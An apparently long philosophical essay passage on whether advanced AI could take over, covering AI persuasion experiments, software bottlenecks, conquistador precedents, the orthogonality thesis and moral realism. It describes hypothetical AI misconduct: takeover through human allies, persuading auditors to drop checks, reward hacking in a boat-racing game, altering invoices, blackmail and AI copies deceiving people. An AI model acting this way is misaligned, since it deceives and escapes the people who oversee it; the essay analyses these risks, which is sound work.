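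We shouldn't expect a machine to match a whole society just because it is somewhat cleverer than any one person. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, joined it.

This is a good argument that one clever machine could not overpower everyone, but a much weaker argument that many machines could not. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating.

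The machines might lack a place in society. How much a person can do with shared knowledge depends on being employed, paid, listened to or elected, and people could deny an AI all of these. The AI that took over Ruth's job might save the building firm a lot of money, but that money would belong to the owner. An AI could get round this by stealing, or by persuading people to act for it. Grace imagines AI systems that have no property or vote but speak so persuasively that people are always at risk of willingly handing them power.

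### Measuring persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence on how persuasive AI systems are. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. They compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

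The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Ordinary recruits moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had helped to choose the topics, had spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them tried again after eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

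In the fourth experiment, an AI and canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children each tried to persuade people to give the charity part of a real £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

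The AI's advantage over debating champions seems to be one of degree rather than a deeper understanding of people, though a change of sides still counts, whatever the reason. The effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

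Shifting people's opinions by two points on a scale is much less than getting them to obey. The participants had also volunteered, were talking to strangers and had little at stake. A system that talked to the same people every week might have a more lasting influence, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test repeated persuasion.

### From code to finished software

Persuasion is the clearest case of AI ability turning quickly into influence. In software, much of a gain in ability can be lost before it produces results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, to reduce the problem of secret AI use in the comparison group.

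Developers who used the full range of tools, including agents that work on their own, made 180 per cent more *commits* (saved batches of changes). They worked on 50 per cent more projects but put out only 30 per cent more *releases* (packaged versions that others can use). The number of lines of code they wrote rose about seventeenfold.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. AI writes the code, but people still have to review it, fit it together and decide when to release it. The researchers estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows, which means that more of one does not make up well for a shortage of the other.

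A simplified version of their model shows why this matters. Let A be the amount of code that AI produces and H the amount of human reviewing, both starting at 1, and suppose for illustration that the two count equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, the formula is:

finished output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by about 21 per cent. However large A becomes, output never rises by more than 26 per cent. Even if an AI wrote code a million times faster, the firm's output would still be limited by how quickly its reviewers could check the code.

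Even finished software may not have much effect. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps appearing across four large marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not risen in any marketplace. The data don't show whether the apps are poor or users need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use.

Narayanan describes this kind of gap in slides based on his essay with Kapoor. The slides distinguish inventing a method from building products on it and from the spread of those products through society. He and Kapoor expect the later stages to keep AI's effects slow. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to them, accepts that they may be right about the pace but denies that the pace shows what the world will look like in fifty years. The formula is consistent with both views. The 26 per cent ceiling exists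 only because H stays fixed, and it would disappear if AI took over the reviewing as well. Human reviewing therefore slows AI down for as long as people keep doing it, and competing firms have a reason to hand it to AI.

### A lead that nobody can counter

Step 3 is the most demanding, because an agent can be rich and persuasive without being beyond anyone's control. Grace argues that an AI agent should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools, not people working unaided. An AI agent making pictures in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using 2022 tools. She expects agents to keep an advantage where events move quickly, but that advantage to matter less for large decisions, when people have time to consult their tools. People may also prefer a slightly worse tool to an agent they can't trust.

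Grace also points out that the usual argument for expecting disaster from AI could be made about corporations. The argument is that AI systems will pursue goals, that the goals will be bad for people, and that the systems will be able to take control. Corporations pursue goals that don't quite match anyone else's, can do things no individual could, and seek power. They cause real trouble, but people mostly keep them under some control. However, a corporation is made up of people who can refuse an order or go to the police, while ten thousand copies of one AI might include none that would.

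History offers some support for step 3. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three small forces that beat far larger opponents. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and brought down an empire of several million people in little more than two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting and gave orders through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, although some of his enemies had more cannon.

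Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. He thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they or their countrymen had done this sort of thing before. He concludes that an AI might take over without miraculous weapons and with only a modest lead in cunning.

A commenter replied that disease was the main reason the conquests succeeded. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his successor before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war, and it wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. In Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, Europeans made no comparable conquests until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first conceded that such takeovers might need a period of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. In a later talk, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

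Albuquerque's case is his best answer, since plague played no part in those victories. But Albuquerque wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he had more help from home than the other two.

Allies mattered at least as much as disease. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look similar, with one group of people using AI advisers to defeat another and the advisers ending up in charge.

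The conquests show that a small party can gain enormous power when its opponents are divided and misjudge it. They are weaker evidence about intelligence, because the advantage Kokotajlo describes came largely from experience, and he only suggests that superior intelligence might have the same effect. The Aztecs also had no conquistadors advising them, whereas a government facing a hostile AI would probably have AI systems too, though these would help only if they were on its side. Kokotajlo notes that the conquistadors fought one another throughout and still won, so rivalry between AIs might not protect people.

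In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them just by improving its own design. A bank that requires two human signatures on every large payment will still require them when the AI preparing the payments is ten times cleverer. These external limits are a better reason for reassurance than any supposed ceiling on intelligence, but they depend on people keeping them in place. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a world with far more advanced AI than today's, and they say they don't know what comes after that.

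People can also remove the limits themselves, because signing every payment is tedious and a rival firm may have stopped doing it. An AI might recommend removing them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

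## Whether intelligence limits what an agent can want

How much a very capable system could do is a separate question from what it would want to do. Bostrom thinks that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so great ability doesn't rule out bad objectives. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after the mathematical word for lines at right angles. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. With a few exceptions, he thinks every region of the graph contains possible agents. They include a dim agent that wants to cure disease, a brilliant one that wants the same, and a brilliant one that wants only to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island.

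If he is right, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee restraint in every possible mind, but it might still produce restraint in the machines people build.

### Hume on reason and desire

The idea dates back to at least 1739, when the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. In his words, reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and without some such desire he wouldn't care about the total. We use reason to discover which causes have which effects, but this knowledge guides us only if we already care about one of the effects.

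Hume allows that a desire can be unreasonable in two ways. It may rest on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit that tastes foul, or it may lead someone to choose means that won't work. In both cases the belief is wrong, and the desire goes away once the person sees the mistake. Otherwise, no desire is contrary to reason, not even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger. On this view, a superintelligence would have fewer false beliefs and choose better means, but its basic desires could be anything.

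Hume also explains why sensible people seem to be ruled by reason. Some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are usually calm. Reasoning feels calm too, so we mistake these desires for reason. If this is right, a physicist who waits her turn may behave well because of a calm liking for other people, and a machine could be as intelligent as she is without having that liking.

Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, he says, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them. It might also be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Or it might have nothing like human beliefs and desires and still steer towards outcomes.

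Bostrom also limits the thesis to intelligence, leaving out rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and predicting what he will do requires knowing how well he plans and what he wants.

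### Three claims with one name

People use "orthogonality thesis" for at least three different claims, which need different evidence:

- The *possibility claim* is that highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal could exist. A workable design would support it, even if nobody ever built the machine. To refute it, someone would have to name an ordinary goal that no highly intelligent agent could have, and explain why.
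- The *likelihood claim* is that the way people build AI will probably produce intelligent systems with bad goals. It needs evidence about training methods, ideally a record of the goals that systems end up with as they become more capable.
- The *no-clue claim* is that knowing how intelligent an agent is tells you nothing about what it wants. Only a survey of many kinds of mind could establish this, and a clear correlation between intelligence and goals would refute it.

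Every combination of intelligence and goals could be possible even if most of the intelligent machines that people build turn out decent, or most turn out dangerous. Similarly, a car maker can paint a van red as easily as a sports car, but if buyers of sports cars ask for red more often, learning that a car is red is some evidence that it is a sports car.

Bostrom's wording makes the two claims easy to confuse. He writes that intelligence and goals can "freely vary", which sounds like the no-clue claim. He then restates the thesis with the words "in principle", which makes it the possibility claim. He confirms in a footnote that he means logical possibility, and adds that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be difficult in practice.

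### Armstrong's case for possibility

Stuart Armstrong defends the possibility claim in *General purpose intelligence*, the draft of a paper he published in 2013. He first concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and it is hard to see how it would have become intelligent in the first place. A goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or five years to check, would cripple any agent that had it. He therefore excludes goals about the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. Bostrom adds that a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal.

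These exceptions give little reason to think that intelligence brings decency. Making paperclips is a simple goal that has nothing to do with being intelligent. Human values are far more complicated, so a limit on the complexity of goals would exclude them before it excluded making paperclips.

Armstrong then argues in three stages:

1. In theory, an ideal agent called AIXI, which would need impossible amounts of computing power, makes the best choices for whatever measure of success someone plugs into it. Suppose an agent like this wanted paperclips and set out to design a machine that could exist in our world and would make as many as possible. If it could succeed, such a machine is possible.
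2. At the human level, people already have an enormous range of goals, from those of saints to those of serial killers, and we could presumably build an AI with any goal that a person has had. The range widens if we consider what people do under threat. Someone with a gun to his head would count sand all day, using all his ingenuity. Armstrong suggests building the gunman into the machine, as a simple component that measures progress and punishes the rest of the system for falling short.
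3. Above the human level, engineers might build an *oracle*, a superintelligence that only answers questions. A human-level AI that wanted paperclips could ask it what each plan would lead to, and carry out the best one. The two together would pursue paperclips with superhuman skill.

The argument from AIXI has a technical flaw. A commenter on the draft pointed out that AIXI maximises a signal arriving at its own sensors, so nobody can simply give it a goal about the outside world. Armstrong accepted the correction, but he can still rely on the oracle argument, which doesn't depend on AIXI.

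The human-level partner in the oracle argument could ask the oracle directly which plan would produce the most paperclips. If it asked only about plans it had thought of, it would probably miss the best ones, just as grandmasters overlooked AlphaZero's best moves. Anyone who rejects the argument has to explain why no such oracle could exist, or why it could answer questions about curing disease but not about making paperclips.

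Armstrong also shows that his opponents have to believe that, for some ordinary goal, a society with a million years and vast resources would fail to build an intelligent machine that pursued it, and that no training or evolution could produce one either. Those who think all superintelligences would converge on a few goals must also believe that designers who saw this coming could not prevent it. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry, to suggest that getting better at a task doesn't give a machine new goals.

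One unconvinced reader of the draft suggested that a machine might need to be good at philosophy to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that being good at philosophy might lead every agent to the same goal. Philosophers dislike arbitrary choices, and the best of them may decide that every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary. Armstrong replied that one could tell the same story about mathematical ability, and asked what made the philosophical version more believable. Neither had evidence. The reader's suggestion is too speculative to show that intelligence limits goals, but it is a fair reason to doubt Armstrong's judgement that convergence is "very unlikely".

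### Rewarding a system for almost anything

Dung argues from the way engineers train AI systems. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that it more often does what brought a high reward. The engineers choose the *reward function*, which is the rule for turning what happened into a number. His argument has four steps:

1. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward function comes from outside the system.
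2. The same training method can make a system excellent at earning reward under more or less any reward function.
3. The reward function determines the system's final goal, at least in the thin sense of what its behaviour steers towards.
4. So in systems trained this way, final goals are independent of the skill with which the system pursues them.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example. The company trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent didn't finish the course, but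 its average score was 20 per cent higher than human players'.

More training of the same kind would have made the agent better at circling. A person who discovered the lagoon might enjoy the trick for a while, but would know that the point of a race is to finish it, which the agent had no concept of.

The example is limited evidence because the agent knew nothing beyond one game. Someone could argue that a system with a wide understanding of the world would learn better goals, and Dung accepts that this is an open question. Engineers can train a game player with almost any reward, but nobody knows whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce the ability to solve complex problems across the real world. If only a few could, intelligence would limit an agent's goals. He adds that the reward must not be too rare, or the system will have nothing to learn from, and that the argument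 may not apply to systems trained in other ways.

Step 3 is also less secure than the others, because a system may learn to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward during training. The boat agent, for instance, might have learned to steer towards the sight of a target rather than to score points. This would make it harder for engineers to choose a system's goals, but it is no reason to expect the goals to be good.

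The philosopher Peter Railton offers a reason to expect an intelligent AI to have good goals. He suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, engineers might not be able to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve problems. Dung answers that this would connect intelligence with moral *understanding*, whereas the thesis is about goals. A confidence trickster, for example, may understand why it is wrong to cheat his victim and do it anyway. Dung's reply supports the possibility claim, but Railton's hypothesis would still count against the likelihood claim if machines usually came to care about moral considerations as they learned to recognise them.

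### An argument that uses one word in two senses

A different objection accepts the orthogonality thesis and denies that it supports fears of disaster. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
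3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it might end the human species.

They think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People defend premise 1 by imagining a mind with much greater versions of our own abilities, which is general intelligence. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, as Bostrom's definition makes clear. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between premises is invalid, just as "rivers have banks" and "banks lend money" don't imply that rivers have something that lends money.

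Müller and Cannon test the argument with each meaning of "intelligence" used throughout. In one version, both premises are about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, change them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to care only about counting sand, for example, could come to wonder why they do. A mind that far surpassed people in every respect should also be able to reflect on its goals and change them, so it is no longer obvious that its goal could be anything whatever.

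Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaZero has plenty of that, at least in chess, but it threatens nobody because it can't consider anything beyond the board. The chess computers in frightening stories realise that they could win more games by controlling the electricity supply or getting rid of their opponents. To do this, they have to look beyond the original task, as a general does when she gives up a battle to win a war. But if a machine can do that, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could not go further and ask whether winning at chess is worth so much.

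Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary superhuman player of the board game Go. People who fear AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they don't expect it to realise that winning honestly is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the machine would have the first two thoughts but not the others.

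### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He begins with four ways that Müller and Cannon say a superintelligence might keep a bad goal: it might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect on them but never do it, reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them without acting on the result.

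Häggström rejects the possibility that a superintelligence would be unable to reflect on its goals, because a machine that couldn't do this would not be a superintelligence. He also rejects the possibility that it would revise its goals but not act on the new ones, because a machine's goal is what it acts to bring about. He expects a superintelligence to reflect on its final goals at least sometimes, so the dispute is about whether it would revise them.

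He thinks it rarely would. An agent deciding whether another goal is better has to judge it by the goal it already has. Suppose the AI that took over Ruth's job wants only to close each month's accounts with no query outstanding, and it considers whether to care about honest books instead. It would compare the two goals by which would leave fewer queries. Honest accounts sometimes raise questions that an altered invoice would avoid, so the AI would keep its goal even though it fully understood the alternative.

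Häggström allows for exceptions. In his example, a more powerful AI captures one that wants paperclips and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will destroy the captive and every paperclip it can find if the captive refuses, but will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the captive obeys. The captive rewrites its final goal because that leads to more paperclips. Bostrom describes milder cases, in which an agent takes on the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals. In all of these cases, the agent adopts the new goal because doing so serves the old one.

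The Go player could step back and ask whether Go matters, but by its own standard nothing else does. Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from coming to believe it. A clever agent can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it will reject the idea because it is clever. He argues that "keeping a promise is better than breaking it" is just as false to an agent that measures "better" by games won. Dung's answer is simpler and doesn't depend on redefining "better". The machine could agree that bribery is wrong, and even write excellent papers on ethics, without caring about any of it.

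Häggström successfully rebuts the charge that the argument switches between meanings of "intelligence". An agent that could find effective means to its goal in almost any setting, including banks, courts and power stations, would be hard to control. Finding those means would require understanding a great deal about people and their ethics, but the agent could use all of that understanding to pursue its original goal. So both premises can be about instrumental intelligence, as long as it is broad enough.

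The reply is weaker on whether an intelligent agent must have a fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maker could not come to see that another goal was worthier. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, paperclips had never been its final goal. He later admits to "a bit of circularity", because opponents dispute that such stable goals are possible. He is thinking of the possibility that moral truths exist and would compel any mind that understood them, but goals could also be unstable for other reasons. He doubts that people have final goals, and he thinks our confusion about what we want is one reason our aims change so easily. An AI with similarly muddled motives might also change its aims on reflection, without any threat or bargain.

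Dung offers two answers. First, human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to accept, at least for food, because some hunger strikers starve themselves to death. Second, training may fix an AI's goals separately from its reasoning, even if nothing similar is true of people. This is more convincing, but it means the stability of an AI's goals depends on how its makers train it.

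### Whether intelligence needs values to work

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects to separating intelligence from values at all. He argues that the two evolved together in living things, and that values guide which facts an organism pays attention to. An animal's eyes pick out what could feed it or hurt it rather than recording a scene neutrally. A berry's bitter taste is unpleasant, and it is also a prediction that the berry will make the animal ill.

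An agent without such a filter would face the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Planning outside chess is even harder. A machine that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to plan for termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, and if it replaced wood with metal to stop the termites, it would have more rust to deal with.

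According to Heylighen, language models avoid the problem because they absorb human values while learning from human writing which continuations are plausible. He puts the probability at zero that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would suggest using human bodies as raw material.

Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent needs some way of telling what is relevant, but this doesn't have to include decent values. AlphaZero also faces too many sequences of moves to check them all, and it plays superbly because it learned from its own games which moves matter for winning. A tiger has values in Heylighen's sense, and they lead it to notice the deer that limps. Even human evolution, which he takes as his model, produced people who enjoyed watching executions as well as people who nursed the sick. The frame problem therefore doesn't refute the possibility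 claim.

Heylighen's argument is stronger against the likelihood claim and the no-clue claim. If the practical way to make a broadly capable machine is to train it on human writing, capable machines may tend to have something like human values. He also argues that forcing such a system to pursue a single measure of success would make it less creative and adaptable, so its makers would have a commercial reason not to do so.

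But human writing includes descriptions of fraud and massacre as well as condemnations of them. Heylighen himself worries that an AI trying to save a user's job might dig up incriminating material and blackmail the user's boss. He wants companies to train models to refuse such steps, which suggests that knowledge doesn't automatically produce good values. Dung points out that companies also train commercial language models with reinforcement learning after the models have learned from text. The finished system's aims therefore come partly from what people wrote and partly from what its makers chose to reward.

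### How far possibility is from probability

To estimate how likely a superintelligence is to have bad goals, one has to know how people would make it. Knowing only that such goals are possible isn't enough. Similarly, a bridge player can be dealt thirteen spades, but the odds depend on how the dealer prepared the pack. The chance is about 1 in 635 billion if the pack is well shuffled, but the hand may be certain if the dealer arranged the cards.

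Bostrom's view that a pi-calculating machine would be easier to build than a benevolent one was reasonable in 2012, when people usually imagined a designer writing the goal into the program, and the boat agent fits it well. The view is less clearly true of a system that learns from human writing, because making such a system devote itself to calculating pi might take more work than making it helpful. In its post about the boat, OpenAI suggested letting the agent learn from human players, because nearly all of them would try to finish the race. That might have given the same learning system a more sensible goal.

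Armstrong expected the thesis to matter less as people learned how AI would really work. He thought that just before the first superintelligence, a machine could still in theory have any goal, but the most likely outcome would be either the goal its designers intended or some particular mistake. Until people knew how AI would work, he saw no grounds for ruling much out.

Intelligence might also restrict an AI's goals without leading every intelligent mind to the same one. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström describes an AI's goal as something that might shift over time until it settles. If it could settle on almost any goal, designers could choose freely, and if it could settle on only one, their choice would make no difference in the end. If it could settle on any of several, the result would depend on the goal the system had after training, and designers would need that goal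 to be close enough to a good one.

Häggström concludes that the argument for existential risk survives, because the chance of a bad outcome remains above zero. That is true, but it would also be true if the chance were one in a billion. He estimates the risk from AI over the next hundred years at about 10 per cent, and he needed a book of further arguments to reach that figure.

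## Whether knowing what is right would make an AI do it

Häggström's account of why a machine would keep its goal leaves one possibility open: moral truths might exist and might move any mind that understood them. Dung draws on earlier work by Häggström to turn this into an argument:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. This is *moral realism*.
2. It is possible to know these truths, so a superintelligence would know them.
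3. Whoever sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. This is *moral internalism*.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

If the argument is sound, nobody would need to give the AI that took over Ruth's job a conscience. It would discover that altering an invoice is wrong, much as it discovers that a column of figures doesn't add up, and discovering this would motivate it to leave the invoice alone. The same would be true of every superintelligence, whatever its makers had trained it to want.

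In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody who knows which of two courses is better willingly takes the worse one. He says people who seem to do so have misjudged the two, as someone might misjudge the size of a distant object. A superintelligence would presumably make few mistakes of that kind.

Immanuel Kant argued in the 1780s that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not, and that reason can move the will without any desire, which Hume had denied. But Kant didn't think rational beings always do right. People have inclinations that compete with the moral law, and they often give in to them. Only a will without such inclinations would always do right, and an AI with a strong drive to make paperclips would not have that kind of will.

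Many philosophers accept at least one of the argument's two main premises. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Dung reports that among metaethicists, who study what morality is rather than which acts are right, 65.35 per cent accept or lean towards realism and 41.18 per cent internalism. *Externalism*, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and not be moved at all, has slightly more support among them than internalism, at 44.80 per cent. Philosophers as a whole are about equally divided, with 41.01 per cent for internalism and 39.33 per cent for externalism (PhilPapers, *Moral motivation*).

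The argument needs both premises. If metaethicists' opinions on the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would accept both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

### Whether a superintelligence would find the moral truth

No experiment could show that moral realism is true, and majority support among specialists shows only that it is a respectable view. If it is false, there are no moral truths of the required kind for a superintelligence to know, and the argument fails at step 1.

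Even if moral realism is true, intelligence might not be enough to find the moral truth. Reasoning is good at exposing contradictions, but two people can each remove every contradiction from their moral views and still disagree. One might think it wrong to kill one person to save five, while the other thinks it a duty. Physicists can look for a measurement to decide between rival theories, but nobody has found an equivalent for ethics. A machine that began with unusual moral assumptions might therefore reason perfectly and still end up with moral beliefs that are consistent but false.

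The essay *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* defends a more modest version of the argument. It argues that intelligence tends to bring true beliefs, including moral ones, and that believing an act is wrong usually gives an agent a motive not to do it. A superintelligence would therefore be very likely, though not certain, to be moral.

A commenter on the essay replied that these are only tendencies and might be weak. Suppose a machine has a 70 per cent chance of being able to find the moral truth, then a 70 per cent chance of believing it, and then a 70 per cent chance of letting that belief govern its goals. The chance of all three is about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The commenter added that the tendencies might become reliable only at the highest levels of intelligence, and a machine could overpower people long before it reached those levels.

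Dung doesn't need to dispute step 2. He thinks the argument fails because of what internalism means.

### The amoralist

Imagine a professor of moral philosophy called Martin. His colleagues on a hospital's ethics committee rely on him because he sees considerations they miss. He can explain exactly why it is wrong to steal from a charity, yet he steals from one and feels no reluctance or guilt. Philosophers use the term *amoralist* for someone who reasons well about morality but is completely unmoved by it.

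Martin looks like a counterexample to internalism, because he seems to judge that stealing is wrong without being motivated to stop. Internalists usually answer that he isn't sincerely making the judgement. He may be using "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong, or he may use the word correctly without fully grasping the concept.

Dung points out that internalists don't deny that someone could talk, advise and steal exactly as Martin does. They deny only that his statements express genuine moral judgements. Internalism is a claim about when we may call something a moral judgement, not a prediction about what such judgements will cause. A superintelligence could likewise announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. As Dung says, it "is not comforting" that internalism would imply the announcement was insincere.

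His reply shows that "know" in step 2 can mean two things. If knowing the moral truth means being able to answer moral questions correctly, a superintelligence would probably know it, but so does Martin, and it doesn't move him. If it includes being moved by that truth, then step 3 holds, but nothing shows that greater intelligence would bring that kind of knowledge.

A realist could answer that Martin is missing a fact. Someone who had read everything about colour but had never seen red might learn something on first seeing it. Similarly, perhaps nobody fully understands that suffering is bad until they care about it. The realist might say that a mind without this understanding would be ignorant of something important and so would not be a superintelligence. But Bostrom defines superintelligence by what a system can do. A machine with this gap that outdid people at nearly everything else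 would be just as dangerous, even if philosophers refused to call it superintelligent.

Dung argues against a strong form of internalism. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Many also accept that other motives can outweigh a moral one. For example, a man who judges that he ought to visit his mother may feel some motivation to go but still stay at home to watch football. On these weaker views, a superintelligence might have some motivation to act morally and still make paperclips.

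### Learning about the world and learning to be good

Martin is invented, but Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real amoralists. Even if they are, they are poor models for a superintelligence. Railton (2020) reports in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that research has found psychopaths have serious deficits in attention and impulse control, and are poor at foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. This makes it hard for them to keep to long-term plans. Railton uses these deficits as part of his argument that moral sensitivity and general problem-solving develop from the same root.

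Most of Railton's evidence comes from children. By the end of their first year, infants have begun to use the situation to tell whether someone acted on purpose. This helps them predict what the person will do next, decide whether the person is a reliable teacher, and judge whether a harmful act was an accident or showed ill will. A child who couldn't do this would be worse at both learning and judging. Brain imaging is consistent with this. The network most active in moral judgement also supports memory, imagining possible futures and working out what other people think, though Railton warns that it is too early for a definite account.

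Dung's distinction between understanding and caring doesn't fully answer Railton's argument. When Railton talks about responding to moral features, he means acting on them as well as noticing them. In their second year, toddlers will try to help a stranger finish a task without encouragement or reward. At three or four, children will resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and will give that as their reason. In Railton's account, children also learn by cooperating. An infant who refused to trust anyone until they had proved reliable would miss the experiences that show her whom to trust.

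The hardest cases for Railton are people with what psychologists call Machiavellian personalities, who can be intelligent and do well for years by taking advantage of others. He answers that exploiting a community that produces knowledge is different from building one. Trust games, in which such people tend to choose the selfish strategy, illustrate the difference. Suppose Anna can hand Ben £10, which the experimenter triples, and Ben then decides how much of the £30 to return. A selfish Ben keeps it all. If everyone in a town were like Ben, nobody would hand over the first £10, so the experimenter would never add the other £20. Railton says that no known human community consists mainly of people who play this way.

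This is a good reason to doubt that a society of amoralists could have invented science. It is less reassuring about an AI, because people have already built the scientific community and published most of what it has learned, and an AI could use that knowledge as a Machiavellian would. Copies of an AI could also be honest with one another while deceiving people. Railton acknowledges something similar in children, who come to prefer people like themselves as they get better at understanding social relations.

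Railton's hypothesis bears on how likely a bad superintelligence is. He doesn't claim that an intelligent machine must be moral. The hypothesis would matter most if machines had to learn roughly the way children do. But children may cooperate partly because they evolved to like it, and if so, copying how they learn would not be enough to reproduce how they behave.

In a 2026 dialogue, *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, the AI safety researcher davidad makes a similar claim about language models. A *natural abstraction* is a concept, such as "tree", that very different learners would all arrive at because it fits the structure of the world. He once took AlphaZero as strong evidence that strategic and moral ability can exist without each other. He still thinks they can, but he now believes that the most efficient way to become good at strategy in the real world involves learning almost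 every human concept, including goodness, and making those concepts more coherent. He thinks that leading models came to grasp goodness in this way sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

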